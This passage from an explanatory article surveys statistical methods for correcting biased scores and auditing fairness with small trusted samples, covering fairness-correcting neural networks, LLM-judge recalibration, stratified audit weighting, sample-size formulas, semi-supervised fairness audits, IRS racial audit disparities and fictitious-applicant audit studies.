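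If 100 people in a population of 10,000 are polled, the remaining 9,900 scores could still go to the other 9,900 people in any order, so a further assumption is needed to narrow this down. Brotto and colleagues assume smoothness, which means that people with similar characteristics should deserve similar scores.

In *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data*, Xu, Honda and colleagues (2019) study the same problem outside fairness. They consider anonymous data, such as a list of incomes with the names removed, and note that matching the incomes to people requires further assumptions. Matching becomes possible if income always rises with some known characteristic, because the highest income then belongs to the person with the most of that characteristic.

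Xu and colleagues instead add comparisons showing which of two people has the higher value. With fair scores, a panel could judge which of two applicants deserves more without scoring either. Given enough comparisons, the method finds the best model when the values are spread evenly, as percentile ranks are. It may not do so for other distributions, although it did about as well as ordinary training in their experiments.

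*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that translate one kind of image into another, such as handwritten digits into printed ones. Such a program can produce the right mix of printed digits and still turn a handwritten 2 into a printed 9. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, one correctly matched pair is enough to rule out all the wrong translations.

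With a single characteristic, x, one pair could be enough. Suppose fair scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and either rise or fall steadily with x. Then only two arrangements are possible, one the mirror image of the other, and polling any one person who isn't exactly in the middle shows which is right.

One of the theorem's conditions is that different inputs always produce different outputs. The fair score x² violates this condition, because people at x = 2 and x = −2 both merit a 4. Almost any score that combines many characteristics into one number will violate it too, since people can deserve a 70 for quite different reasons.

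### A theorem about the polled people

Brotto and colleagues prove two bounds for the network that minimizes the total. Its squared error on the polled people is at most λ times the Wasserstein distance of any network that scores the polled people perfectly. Its Wasserstein distance is at most 1/λ times the squared error on the polled people for any network that matches the fair distribution perfectly.

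The proof uses the fact that the best network's total can't be larger than any other network's. Its total is therefore at most the distance term of any network that is perfect on the polled people, and at most the squared errors of any network that is perfect on the distribution. If some network is perfect on both, these bounds are zero, so the best network must also be perfect on both.

The theorem says nothing about whether the unpolled people get the right scores. To see how much room this leaves, suppose the fair score is x² and the panel has polled people at x = −1 and x = 3, who merit 1 and 9. Now consider a wrong rule:

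((x + 3)/2)²

When x is spread evenly between −3 and 3, (x + 3)/2 and |x| are both spread evenly between 0 and 3. The two rules therefore give the same distribution of scores, and they agree on both polled people.

| x | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair score, x² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong rule | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |

The total is zero for both rules, so the theorem can't distinguish them. But the wrong rule's average squared error over the whole population is 10.8, compared with 12 from the bias in the original records and 7.2 from giving everyone the average score of 3. The wrong rule is also perfectly smooth, so smoothness doesn't exclude it either.

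Polling a third person at any other value of x would show that this rule is wrong. Other wrong rules would remain, because swapping the scores of any two unpolled people leaves the total at zero. As more people are polled, the remaining wrong rules must bend more and more sharply to pass through all the polled scores, so requiring the rule to be smooth helps rule them out.

### Results on simulated people

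Brotto and colleagues first tried instrumental variables on the one-variable case. Two instruments gave a poor estimate, while ten and twenty-five gave better estimates that still had visible errors. These results are hard to interpret because an instrument must be related to people's characteristics, x, and the paper describes drawing the instruments at random without mentioning x.

They then trained the network on the same case without polling anyone, so that only the distance term counted. On the plot, the corrected scores can't be told apart from x². For a test, they shifted the range of x by a random amount of up to half a unit and generated 1,000 new people. The average squared error was 0.054, compared with 7.2 for always guessing the mean. (The paper prints 0.005, but its total of 53.576 divided by 1,000 gives 0.054.) The network did better than the instruments, but only the network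 had been given the true distribution of fair scores.

The two-variable cases are harder. Brotto and colleagues placed 10,000 people on a square grid, with x₁ and x₂ each taking 100 values from −3 to 3. In the first case, the fair score is √(x₁² + x₂²), and the average bias is

0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + x₁x₂

The last term is the combined effect of two sources of bias, such as age and wealth. It can be very large. A person at (3, 3) and a person at (3, −3) both merit a score of 4.2, but their records average 14.4 and −4.8.

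Without polled people, the network produced the right set of scores but swapped those in the upper and lower parts of the grid. Brotto and colleagues then polled a random 1% of the population (100 people) and set λ to 1. The average squared error fell to 0.0007 in the population used for training and 0.012 in a shifted population.

The second case uses sin(x₁²) + cos(x₂²), a fair score that rises and falls in waves, faster towards the edges of the grid. The errors with 100 people polled were 0.006 and 0.57. (Here the paper prints 0.52, but its total again gives a different figure.)

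Brotto and colleagues also varied the number of polled people, repeating each setting ten times. The table gives the average squared error and its standard deviation across the repetitions.

| People polled, of 10,000 | Error in the training population | Error in a shifted population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.710 ± 0.121 | 0.909 ± 0.221 |
| 20 | 0.276 ± 0.105 | 0.642 ± 0.293 |
| 40 | 0.115 ± 0.123 | 0.506 ± 0.245 |
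| 60 | 0.054 ± 0.069 | 0.338 ± 0.238 |
| 80 | 0.013 ± 0.011 | 0.375 ± 0.261 |
| 100 | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.321 ± 0.122 |

The paper doesn't specify which fair score the table uses, but the last row fits the one with waves much better than the other. If the table does use the score with waves, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 0.88. Without polled people, the network's error was slightly lower than this in the training population and slightly higher in the shifted one.

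The training column is more relevant to an institution that only wants to correct its existing files. It covers all 10,000 people, and with 100 of them polled, the error is about 1% of the error from guessing. The shifted population shows how well the correction carries over to new people. There the error is still more than a third of the error from guessing, and polling more than 60 people made no clear difference.

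An error of 0.321 shows that the network learned something it could reuse, because a program that ignored the new records and gave each place on the grid its old fair score would have an average error of about 0.77. But there is no comparison with a simple curve fitted to the 100 polled scores alone. That comparison would show how much the biased records and the Wasserstein distance add.

### A standard that changes

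What counts as fair may change, so Brotto and colleagues also tested whether the network could adapt when the fair score changed during training. They started with 0.25 sin(x₁²) + 1.75 cos(x₂²) and changed it three times, once every 5,000 rounds, ending with sin(x₁²) + cos(x₂²). The errors jumped at each change and then fell quickly. In a second sequence, the functions oscillated faster after each change, up to sin(4x₁²) + cos(4x₂²). This took twice as many rounds of training, but they report that the network adapted to these changes too, without polling more people.

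Each time the standard changed, the total that the network was minimising switched to the new fair scores for the polled people and the new distribution for everybody, so the network didn't have to detect the change itself. An insurer would have to call its specialists back to re-score the sample and revise the list of fair scores. The test shows that the network can then be retrained without starting from scratch.

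Some of these results are better than the method described in the paper should produce. Near the edges of the grid, the last standard completes a wave every 0.26 units. The 100 polled people are about 0.6 units apart, too far to trace such waves, and the smoothing step removes almost all of them from the records.

The success in the one-variable case without polled people is also puzzling. Brotto and colleagues attribute it to the smoothed scores already being close to the truth. But the smoothed scores rank people at x = 2 above people at x = −3, and the fair scores rank them the other way round. A correction that changed the smoothed scores as little as possible while matching the distribution would keep their order, as with the three applicants, and would give people at x = 1 a score of 4 instead of 1. Perhaps the training happened to favour the right arrangement, or perhaps the distance,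 as the software computed it, carried some information about who had which score. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell, and it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on its numbers.

### What an institution would have to know

The simulations calculate the distribution of fair scores from a list of the entire population's true fair scores that doesn't show which score belongs to whom. No real institution has such a list. Brotto and colleagues suggest that economists, sociologists, lawyers and other specialists could supply the distribution, or that an insurer could compare the small city with an "ideal version" of itself that takes place of residence into account fairly.

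Another option is to estimate the distribution from the poll. If fair scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the distribution in a random sample of 100 people will typically be about three points from the true one in Wasserstein distance. That may be good enough for some purposes, but the simulations don't test it.

A mistake in the distribution could be hard to notice. Suppose the specialists' list is five points too high throughout. A flexible enough network can give the 100 polled people exactly their fair scores and everyone else five points too many. The squared error is then zero and the distance is almost zero. The institution would discover the problem only if it had polled extra people and kept their scores out of training.

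The distribution also covers the population as a whole and doesn't specify how the scores should be divided between older and younger people. At the invented firm, a corrected list could match the fair distribution perfectly and still place every applicant over fifty near the bottom. Only data from the polled people can show that this ranking is wrong.

The second requirement is that the fair score be smooth. Brotto and colleagues explain that their network produces functions made of straight pieces, so one polled score is a good guide to the scores around it. They expect to need many more polled people when the fair score has sudden jumps. A fair insurance premium might well jump this way, for example between drivers with and without a recent conviction.

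Even a smooth score can cause difficulties if it changes quickly. In the two-variable cases, the smoothing step averages over a neighbourhood about 0.3 units wide in each direction. Near the edges, this flattens the waves of sin(x₁²) to about a fifth of their height, and the network has to restore their height.

The polled scores have to be right. If the reviewers took eight points off older applicants and the panel takes off three, a network with zero error on the polled people will still leave the three-point penalty in place.

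The design of the networks also makes them hard to use in practice. The one-variable network takes in all 1,000 smoothed scores at once and puts out 1,000 corrected ones. It has about three million weights, and each weight in its first layer is tied to one position in the list. Because x isn't an input, only a score's position identifies the person it belongs to. The network therefore can't score a single new applicant or accept a list of 1,001. The two-variable network works on the whole 100-by-100 grid in the same way.

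A grid is impractical for real applicants, because ten characteristics of 100 levels each would give it 10²⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty. The obvious alternative is a network that takes one person's file and recorded score at a time. The same total could be used to train this network, but the reported results might not hold for it.

### Tests on real material

Brotto and colleagues use only synthetic data in the paper and leave real data to future work. Brotto's doctoral thesis, *Inverse problems applied to blind source separation and fair machine learning*, includes the method and also tests it on synthetic data. The general idea of correcting many easily obtained scores with a few trusted ones has spread more widely, mainly because developers now use language models to grade the answers of other language models.

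*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) used 1,700 real answers written by AI systems, with GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 5 serving as the fair scores. Morandi simulated a biased judge who marked about 0.7 points too low, compressed the scores into a narrower range and sometimes rewarded wordy answers. The table gives the average size of the error on 200 answers kept for testing.

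| Correction | 100 answers re-scored | 1,500 answers re-scored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

Re-scoring 100 answers was enough to halve the error. The straight line didn't improve with more answers, and fifty repetitions with new random draws confirmed this. The network kept improving because it could also fit the curved part of the simulated bias. Morandi ran the network only once, so its small lead over the line at 100 answers may be due to chance.

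Both of Morandi's corrections depend only on the recorded score, so two answers with the same score always get the same correction. This won't work for many biases against people. In the x² example, people at x = 1 merit 1 and people at x = −3 merit 9, but both groups have an average recorded score of 3. The best single corrected score for both would be 5, which is wrong by four points for each group.

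*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) deals with this by including the source of the bias as an input to the correction. AI judges often give higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality, so its correction uses the length of the answer as well as the score, which improved the ranking of the systems under evaluation. The invented firm could use age in the same way. It could estimate from the polled applicants how the mark-down varies with age, then correct each record by the amount for that applicant's age.

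*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* comes closer to everyday records. In this 2026 study, a jury of AI models graded diagnoses from real hospital cases more strictly than a panel of experts did. The researchers recalibrated the jury using 330 of the panel's scores, 300 for diagnoses by AI models and 30 for diagnoses by the hospital's wards. The gap between the best and worst performers shrank from 29% to 13%. The average difference between jury and panel disappeared, but the method guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that individual scores became more accurate. The correction also never reverses the recorded order of two cases, and the x² example requires such reversals.

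Some studies use real data with artificial bias. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) combines a small set of human ratings of real online comments with a large set of labels that are biased against identity groups. A model generated the biased labels because the dataset came with only one set of labels.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested their method on real labelling errors in a collection of celebrity photographs. The labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open are often wrong, and the errors correlate with other features, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Training on cleaned labels improved a standard accuracy measure by about 10%. Their method, which models how the errors depend on the other features, achieved part of that gain.

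Their data on 856 students would suit a direct test of polling, since they contain a biased human guess and a real exam result for every student. A researcher could reveal the results of fifty students chosen at random, use them to correct the guesses about the other 806, and compare the corrected guesses with the results. Because the exam data record only a pass or a fail, the researcher would first need to adapt the method to yes-or-no outcomes.

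## Whom should an audit examine, and how many people?

Correcting every individual's score from a small sample takes strong assumptions about how the bias varies from person to person. Many institutions only need averages. A regulator, for example, may want to know how far a firm underrates older applicants, or whether one reviewer rates women more harshly than another reviewer does. Averages are much easier to correct, and if the audit examines the right people, the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about how the bias varies.

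### Correcting an average

Suppose the invented firm has 5,000 applicants over fifty on file, with an average recorded score of 52. A panel re-examines 100 of them, picked at random, and finds that their fair scores are on average 7.6 points higher than their recorded scores. The estimate of the group's average fair score is then 52 + 7.6 = 59.6. In symbols, it is

(1/N) Σ Yᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Y\*ᵢ − Yᵢ)

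where the first sum covers all N people in the group and the second covers the n people in the audit. The correction, Y\* − Y, is the bias term U with its sign reversed.

The firm could instead ignore its records and average the panel's 100 fair scores. If fair scores have a standard deviation of 20, that average has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2. If the firm uses its records, the uncertainty comes only from the corrections. If these have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 8/√100 = 0.8. To reach 0.8 without the records, the panel would need to examine (20/0.8)² = 625 people.

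The precision depends on how much the corrections vary, not on how large they are. If the reviewers had taken exactly eight points off everyone, a single audit would reveal the whole bias. If the corrections varied more than the fair scores do, using the records would make the estimate worse. When recorded and fair scores are equally spread out, this happens if their correlation, ρ, is below one half (it is 0.92 in the example). An auditor can prevent this by multiplying the recorded scores by a constant in both sums. The best constant leaves a variance of 1 − ρ² times what the panel's scores alone would give, so even poor records don't make the estimate worse.

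More records can't replace audits, because only audits show how wrong the records are. Another 50,000 unaudited scores would not change the 0.8. The full data give a precise but biased estimate, and the analyst uses a hand-checked sample to measure the bias and remove it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this method from survey statistics of the 1930s to its modern form, prediction-powered inference, in which a machine's predictions replace the recorded scores.

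The method corrects the average score but not individual scores. If the firm added 7.6 points to every older applicant's score, a typical score would still be wrong by about eight points.

### People who complain are not typical

An institution that wants to check its decisions often starts with the complaints. Suppose the firm rejected 1,000 older applicants, 200 of them wrongly. Half of those 200 complain, and so do 5% of the other 800. The panel receives 140 complaints and upholds 100 of them, or 71%, although only 20% of the 1,000 rejections were wrong.

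Ten times as many complaints would still give an estimate of 71%. A random sample of only 50 rejected applicants would have a margin of error of about eleven points, but its estimates would be centered on the right number. Nobody can correct the 71% without knowing how much more likely wronged applicants are to complain, and finding that out requires knowing the fair decisions the audit is trying to find. Complaints are still a good way to find individual mistakes.

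Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, point out that an agency auditing a company's model faces this problem, because people the model treats unfairly are more likely to ask for an audit. They simulated it with census data on the incomes of 46,447 people, using race as the sensitive attribute. About 15% of them counted as victims of discrimination. The researchers drew audit samples of about 460 people in which this share was higher or lower than in the full data, then compared two ways of finding the victims.

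One audit looked for differences between people within the sample. The second ran the model twice for each person, changing only the race. It then averaged the predictions over characteristics that shouldn't affect the decision, using population shares from a source such as a census. When the model was a neural network, the first audit found between 39% and 46% of the victims, depending on the mix of cases, and the second found about 70%. Between 60% and 81% of the cases the first audit reported were real, compared with 90% to 95% for the second.

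The second audit works even with an unrepresentative sample because the sample only determines whose cases it tests, while the answer for each case comes from the model and the census. The second audit also had more information than the first, so the sampling may not explain the whole difference. This solution works only for models, because an auditor can rerun a model on the same file with a different race but can't do that with last year's reviewers.

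The averaging step also affects what an audit detects. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model predicts a high salary for two thirds of White employees and one third of Black employees with the same education. But its predictions are identical for everyone with the same education in the same suburb, so an audit that compares only neighbours misses the racial gap.

### What a check of flagged cases misses

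Another common shortcut is to check only the cases where a system flagged something or gave a positive answer. Farahat shows how misleading this can be. In the study, an AI language model labelled the jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn advertisements as remote or not. The aim was to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than other jobs in similar industries and at similar levels.

Employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote, but the model flagged only 2,450. Judging by the text of the advertisements, about 95% of its flags were right, so someone who checked only the flagged jobs would have been satisfied. But the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote, and these paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught. It tended to catch short advertisements that announced remote work at the top, and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long ones were usually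 for better-paid jobs.

Farahat used the employers' answers to correct one kind of error at a time and see which errors distorted the estimate. The table gives the estimated difference in the logarithm of pay, where 0.15 means remote jobs pay about 16% more.

| Labels used | Estimated pay difference |
|---|---|
| Employers' own answers | 0.150 |
| AI labels | 0.086 |
| AI labels without the wrong flags | 0.077 |
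| AI labels with the missed jobs restored | 0.153 |
| AI labels with the same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

Removing the wrong flags didn't reduce the bias, but restoring the missed jobs eliminated it. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. The firm's rejected applicants correspond to the unflagged jobs. An audit of only the people the firm interviewed could find that nearly all of them deserved an interview, but it would leave out rejected applicants such as the 58-year-old woman.

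Finding missed cases takes a lot of reading because they are scattered among many more correct ones. In the tenth of advertisements where remote work was rarest, 3,536 were unflagged, and 44 of those were for remote jobs. A person reading 100 of the unflagged advertisements at random would expect to find about one. Farahat audited 650 advertisements, both flagged and unflagged, with readers who couldn't see the salary. The corrected pay difference was about 0.14.

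About half of the missed advertisements had no information about where the work would take place, so reading them more carefully didn't settle whether the jobs were remote. Farahat therefore calculated the results twice, once using the employer's answer for these advertisements and once counting them as not remote.

This result comes from one dataset and one model, and missed cases aren't always the bigger problem. Farahat proves that when the errors are random and the category is rare, wrong flags usually do more harm. An auditor can check which applies with a small pilot that covers both flagged and unflagged cases. In this study, after the first 350 audits, the estimated share of the bias due to missed jobs was already 91%, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%.

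### Repairing a deliberately uneven sample

A good audit often examines some kinds of people more heavily than others. This does no harm if the auditor sets each person's chance of selection in advance and keeps a record of it. Let πᵢ be that chance for person i. The estimate becomes

(1/N) Σ Yᵢ + (1/N) Σ (Y\*ᵢ − Yᵢ)/πᵢ

Someone with a one-in-ten chance of being audited counts ten times in the estimate, because they stand for ten people like them. The estimate is right on average however the errors vary, including with merit or age, as long as everyone has some chance of being audited.

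Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applications on file, and its auditors examine a tenth of the refusals and half of the approvals.

| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Applications on file | 900 | 100 |
| Applications audited | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions found | 18 | 5 |
| Applications that each audit stands for | 10 | 2 |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 180 | 10 |

The bank should have approved about 100 − 10 + 180 = 270 applications, or 27% instead of 10%. Without the weights, the auditors would have added the average correction among the 140 audited cases to the 10% and gotten 19%. If they had examined only the approvals, they would have concluded that the fair rate was 9%.

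The same 140 audits could have given a more precise answer. Jerzy Neyman worked out the best allocation in 1934: the number of audits in each category should be proportional to the category's size times the standard deviation of its corrections. The standard deviations are 0.4 for refusals and 0.3 for approvals, so the best split is 129 refusals and 11 approvals. This split lowers the standard error of the fair approval rate from 3.6 percentage points to 3.1.

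For a large file, the same reasoning gives the number of audits needed to reach a standard error of s:

n = (Σ Wₖ Sₖ)² / s²

Wₖ is the share of the file in category k, and Sₖ is the standard deviation of its corrections. For the bank, the sum of WₖSₖ is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39, so it needs about 380 audits to get a standard error of two points.

The auditor has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot, and a small pilot may find no errors in some category. The formula would then assign no further audits to that category. Farahat avoids this with the rule of three, which says that if n checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 30 checks with no errors, for example, it could still be about 10%. The auditor can also combine the pilot and the main audit. An application with a 10% chance of selection in the pilot and a 20% chance in the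 main audit has a 28% chance of being in at least one of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

### Small groups set the size

Auditors usually want to compare groups, and the smallest group then determines how many people they need. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give this formula for detecting a gap of τ between two groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)] / τ²

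Here p is the share of the sample that comes from the first group, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the quantity of interest varies within each group. The two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real gap. With the conventional choices of 5% and 20%, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.8. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people.

Their example is a model that predicts who in an American survey earns more than $50,000. It predicts a high income for 44% of White people and 35% of Black people. An auditor would need 855 people to detect that gap with the best split between the two groups, which is close to half and half. But Black people made up only 6.6% of the data. By the same formula, an auditor whose sample had that proportion would need about 3,400 people, of whom about 220 would be Black.

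An audit can compare how often the model predicts a high income for each group without knowing anyone's actual income. Comparing the model's errors requires knowing actual incomes and usually takes more people. The model recognised 79% of the White high earners and 68% of the Black ones. This gap is wider than the first, but detecting it takes 1,379 people because only high earners provide information about it. Detecting a three-point gap in how often the model correctly predicts a low income takes 6,540.

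Groups defined by several characteristics are smaller still. If 200 of a firm's 10,000 applicants are older women from an ethnic minority, a random audit of 400 people will include about eight of them. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of the group's average is then 2.8 points. If the firm instead audits 100 of these women and 300 other applicants, the group's standard error falls to 0.8 or less. The weights keep the overall average right, since each of the 100 women counts as two people and each of the other applicants audited as about 33. The standard error for all applicants together rises only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45.

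### Getting more from a few trusted labels

Hospitals often have a model's predictions for tens of thousands of patients but a doctor's diagnosis for only a few hundred. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) uses both to compare a model's error rates between groups. Its method, Infairness, treats each group separately. It uses the patients whom doctors have checked to fit a rule that estimates a patient's chance of having the disease from the model's prediction and other facts, such as age. It then applies the rule to the patients whom doctors have not checked and uses the estimated chances in place of the missing diagnoses.

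Suppose a model flags 200 of the 1,000 unchecked patients in one group. Among the checked patients, 60% of those it flagged and 10% of the rest had the disease. The auditor would then expect 120 cases among the flagged patients and 80 among the others, so the model catches about 60% of the cases. This estimate is more precise than one from the checked patients alone, because the auditor can count how many patients the model flags instead of estimating that number from a few hundred checked patients.

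Gao and Gronsbell prove that, with enough data, the method gives the right answer even if the fitted rule has the wrong shape, provided the rule includes a constant, the model's score and its yes-or-no decision. The fitting procedure then makes the rule's errors average zero among both flagged and unflagged patients in the checked sample, which has the same effect as adding the average correction. Their proof that the method reduces the variance requires the rule to have the right shape.

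In 10,000 simulations with 400 checked cases and 20,000 unchecked ones, an older method that assumes a particular relationship between the score and the outcome did well when that assumption was true. When it was false, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time, and less than 40% of the time when the number of checked cases rose to 1,000. Infairness's intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

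The researchers also ran two medical audits. The first tested a model that detects depression from hospital records, using 872 patients with a trusted diagnosis and 28,766 without one. Infairness cut the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, so about 490 diagnoses with Infairness would have given the same precision as 872 without it. The audit found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

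The second tested a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using 500 images that radiologists had labelled and 64,740 others. The variance of the estimated gap between men and women fell by 61% for detected cases and by about 49% for false alarms. (The paper prints 56% for false alarms, but its own efficiency ratio of 1.97 gives 49%.) False alarms were about equally common for both sexes, but how often the model detected real cases may have differed.

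The guarantee depends on doctors checking a random sample, either of everyone or within each group. If they instead check the patients who worry them most, the method needs weights like the bank's. The method also can't make up for a group being very small. In a simulation with 100 checked cases, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

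### When the trusted labels belong to other cases

Sometimes a panel has examined a set of cases, but not the ones that a particular reviewer decided. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, try to measure the reviewer's bias anyway. They define bias as the gap between two groups in the share of deserving people who get a yes. Their method has four steps:

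1. Train a separate model to imitate each reviewer, using that reviewer's own past decisions.
2. Adjust the model's cut-off for each group until the number of yeses it predicts is the same multiple, c, of the number the reviewer gave.
3. Run the model on the panel's cases to predict what the reviewer would have decided.
4. Compare these predictions with the panel's decisions, calculate the gap between the groups, and divide it by c.

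Suppose the panel found that 80 women and 80 men deserved promotion. The model of one manager, with c = 1, promotes 48 of these women and 72 of these men. The estimated rates are 60% and 90%, so the manager's bias against women is about 30 percentage points. The second step keeps the model from adding its own bias, which it could do by predicting too few yeses for a group that rarely gets one.

Dong and colleagues prove that the method recovers the size of each reviewer's bias and the ranking of the reviewers if the imitating models have the correct form. The proof assumes that the model's prediction adds no information about what a person deserves once the reviewer's decision is known, and that the decision adds none once the prediction is known. If the model and the reviewer ever disagree, both conditions can hold only if the decisions are unrelated to merit. The calculation itself requires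 only that people who get a yes from the model are deserving as often as those who get a yes from the reviewer. But the theorem gives little assurance about an imperfect imitation, so the tests matter more.

The tests combined simulated decisions with real characteristics from four datasets, which covered incomes, credit, employees and hospital readmissions. In each dataset, ten artificial reviewers approved about 95% of deserving men but between 50% and 90% of deserving women. Some ranked women correctly but set the threshold for approving them too high, while others misjudged a characteristic and ranked women wrongly. To imitate the decisions, the researchers deliberately used a different kind of model from the one that generated them.

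The table gives the average error in the estimated bias, in percentage points, for reviewers who ranked women correctly when a fifth of people deserved a yes. The panel had judged either 100 or 400 people from each group. The alternative method trains a model to predict the panel's decisions and compares the reviewers with the model's predictions.

| Dataset | Imitating reviewers, 100 | Imitating reviewers, 400 | Imitating the panel, 100 | Imitating the panel, 400 |
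|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.2 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Credit | 12.9 | 8.9 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Employees | 8.2 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| Readmissions | 8.1 | 5.0 | 13.7 | 10.5 |

Across all settings, imitating the reviewers gave a smaller error than imitating the panel in 62 of 64 comparisons, probably because a reviewer leaves thousands of decisions to learn from, while the panel leaves a few hundred.

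The method also beat a simple comparison of approval rates, which was off by about 15 to 25 points in these tests. Part of that lead arises because approval rates are calculated over everyone, while the bias being measured affects only deserving people. If a fifth of each group deserves approval, a reviewer whose rate of overlooking deserving people is 30 percentage points higher for women than for men creates a gap of only six points in approval rates.

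With errors of five to nine points, the method can tell the worst reviewers, whose biases were about 40 points, from the best, whose biases were about 5. It may not be able to tell neighbours in the ranking apart, since they differed by only four points. It also assumes that all the reviewers and the panel see the same mix of cases. If one manager handles the difficult promotions, or if the panel mostly examines disputed ones, the comparison is no longer fair. None of the reviewers in these tests were real, and real reviewers' habits may be harder to imitate.

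### Random tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, chooses most of its audits because something about a tax return suggests an error. Its National Research Program also examines returns drawn at random. The programme samples some kinds of return more heavily than others, then weights the results to represent all taxpayers. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formulas it uses to select returns for ordinary audits.

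Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used both kinds of audit in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025. They began with about 148 million returns for 2014 and roughly 780,000 ordinary audits. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They used two calculations whose errors should run in opposite directions, and concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the difference arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Black taxpayers made an estimated 21% of the claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants.

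These numbers alone don't show that the selection was unfair, because the selected returns might have contained more unpaid tax. Ordinary audits can't settle the question because their results are selective labels, meaning they cover only the returns that the IRS chose to audit. The other returns might have contained larger sums of unpaid tax.

The random audits also covered returns that the IRS would normally have left alone. The researchers could therefore use research audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare whom different selection rules would have picked from the same taxpayers and how much unpaid tax each rule would have found. They found that a rule designed to find the most unpaid tax would not audit Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. Trying to avoid audits that find nothing, or looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to raise the rate for Black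 taxpayers.

An agency's aim can greatly affect whom it audits. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of containing a $2,000 error in a credit, and another has a 50% chance of understating business income tax by $20,000. An agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible will choose the first. An agency that wants to recover the most money will choose the second, which would yield $10,000 on average, compared with $1,800 for the first. Neither rule uses race, but if Black taxpayers file more returns of the first kind, the agency's choice of aim changes how often it audits them.

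The research audits are an imperfect measure of what people owe, because examiners can overlook hidden income. If they overlook more of it in one group, the comparison between groups will be biased. The estimates of race add uncertainty too. Still, in May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate's finance committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates than would be expected from their share of the population. Later that year, Werfel said the agency would substantially reduce the number of audits by letter that focus on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar benefits.

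## What do experiments with fictitious applicants add?

A panel that re-examines real cases has to decide what each person deserved, and its members may share the reviewers' bias. In an audit study, researchers write applications for fictitious people, assign the sensitive attribute at random, send the applications to real employers and count the replies. They don't need to know which applications deserve a reply, because random assignment divides the deserving ones about equally between the groups.

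The US housing department pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minority buyers and renters, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Researchers have since used it in many other fields, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with fictitious résumés.

### What random assignment settles

If researchers assign age at random, the average fair score is the same for both age groups, apart from chance:

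E[Y\* | younger] = E[Y\* | older]

Since Y\* = Y − U, it follows that

E[Y | younger] − E[Y | older] = E[U | younger] − E[U | older]

The left side is the gap in recorded scores or callback rates, which anyone can calculate. The right side is the difference in average bias. With ordinary records, the first equation is an assumption that no data can confirm, but in an audit study it follows from the design.

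Suppose the invented firm adds 400 fictitious applications to those its reviewers score, and gives a randomly chosen half of the fictitious applicants an age over fifty. If the older half score eight points lower on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 20, the firm can estimate the mark-down to within about four points either way, without asking anyone what the applications merit. It could also vary the applications' strength at random to find out whether strong older applicants lose fewer points than weak ones.

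The gap alone doesn't show where the fair rate lies, as with the bank that approved 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Opposite errors can also cancel out. If some employers refused eight older applicants because of their age while others called back three because of it, the audit would show a shortfall of five callbacks.

### Which employer discriminated?

Replies also depend partly on luck, so even a matched pair of applications can't prove that a particular refusal was wrong. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, work out how much the replies from one job reveal. Suppose an employer receives two applications with White-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and calls back only the White pair. An even-handed employer that called two of the four would choose that pair one time in six. Among the jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data that made exactly two callbacks,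 Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% were even-handed, and 34% called only the White pair. The chance that a job with this pattern was even-handed is therefore at most

(1/6) × 0.56 / 0.34 = 0.27

For a later experiment with résumés of recent graduates, they put the maximum at 15%, but their fuller model of the same data gives 38%. These probabilities are therefore themselves uncertain.

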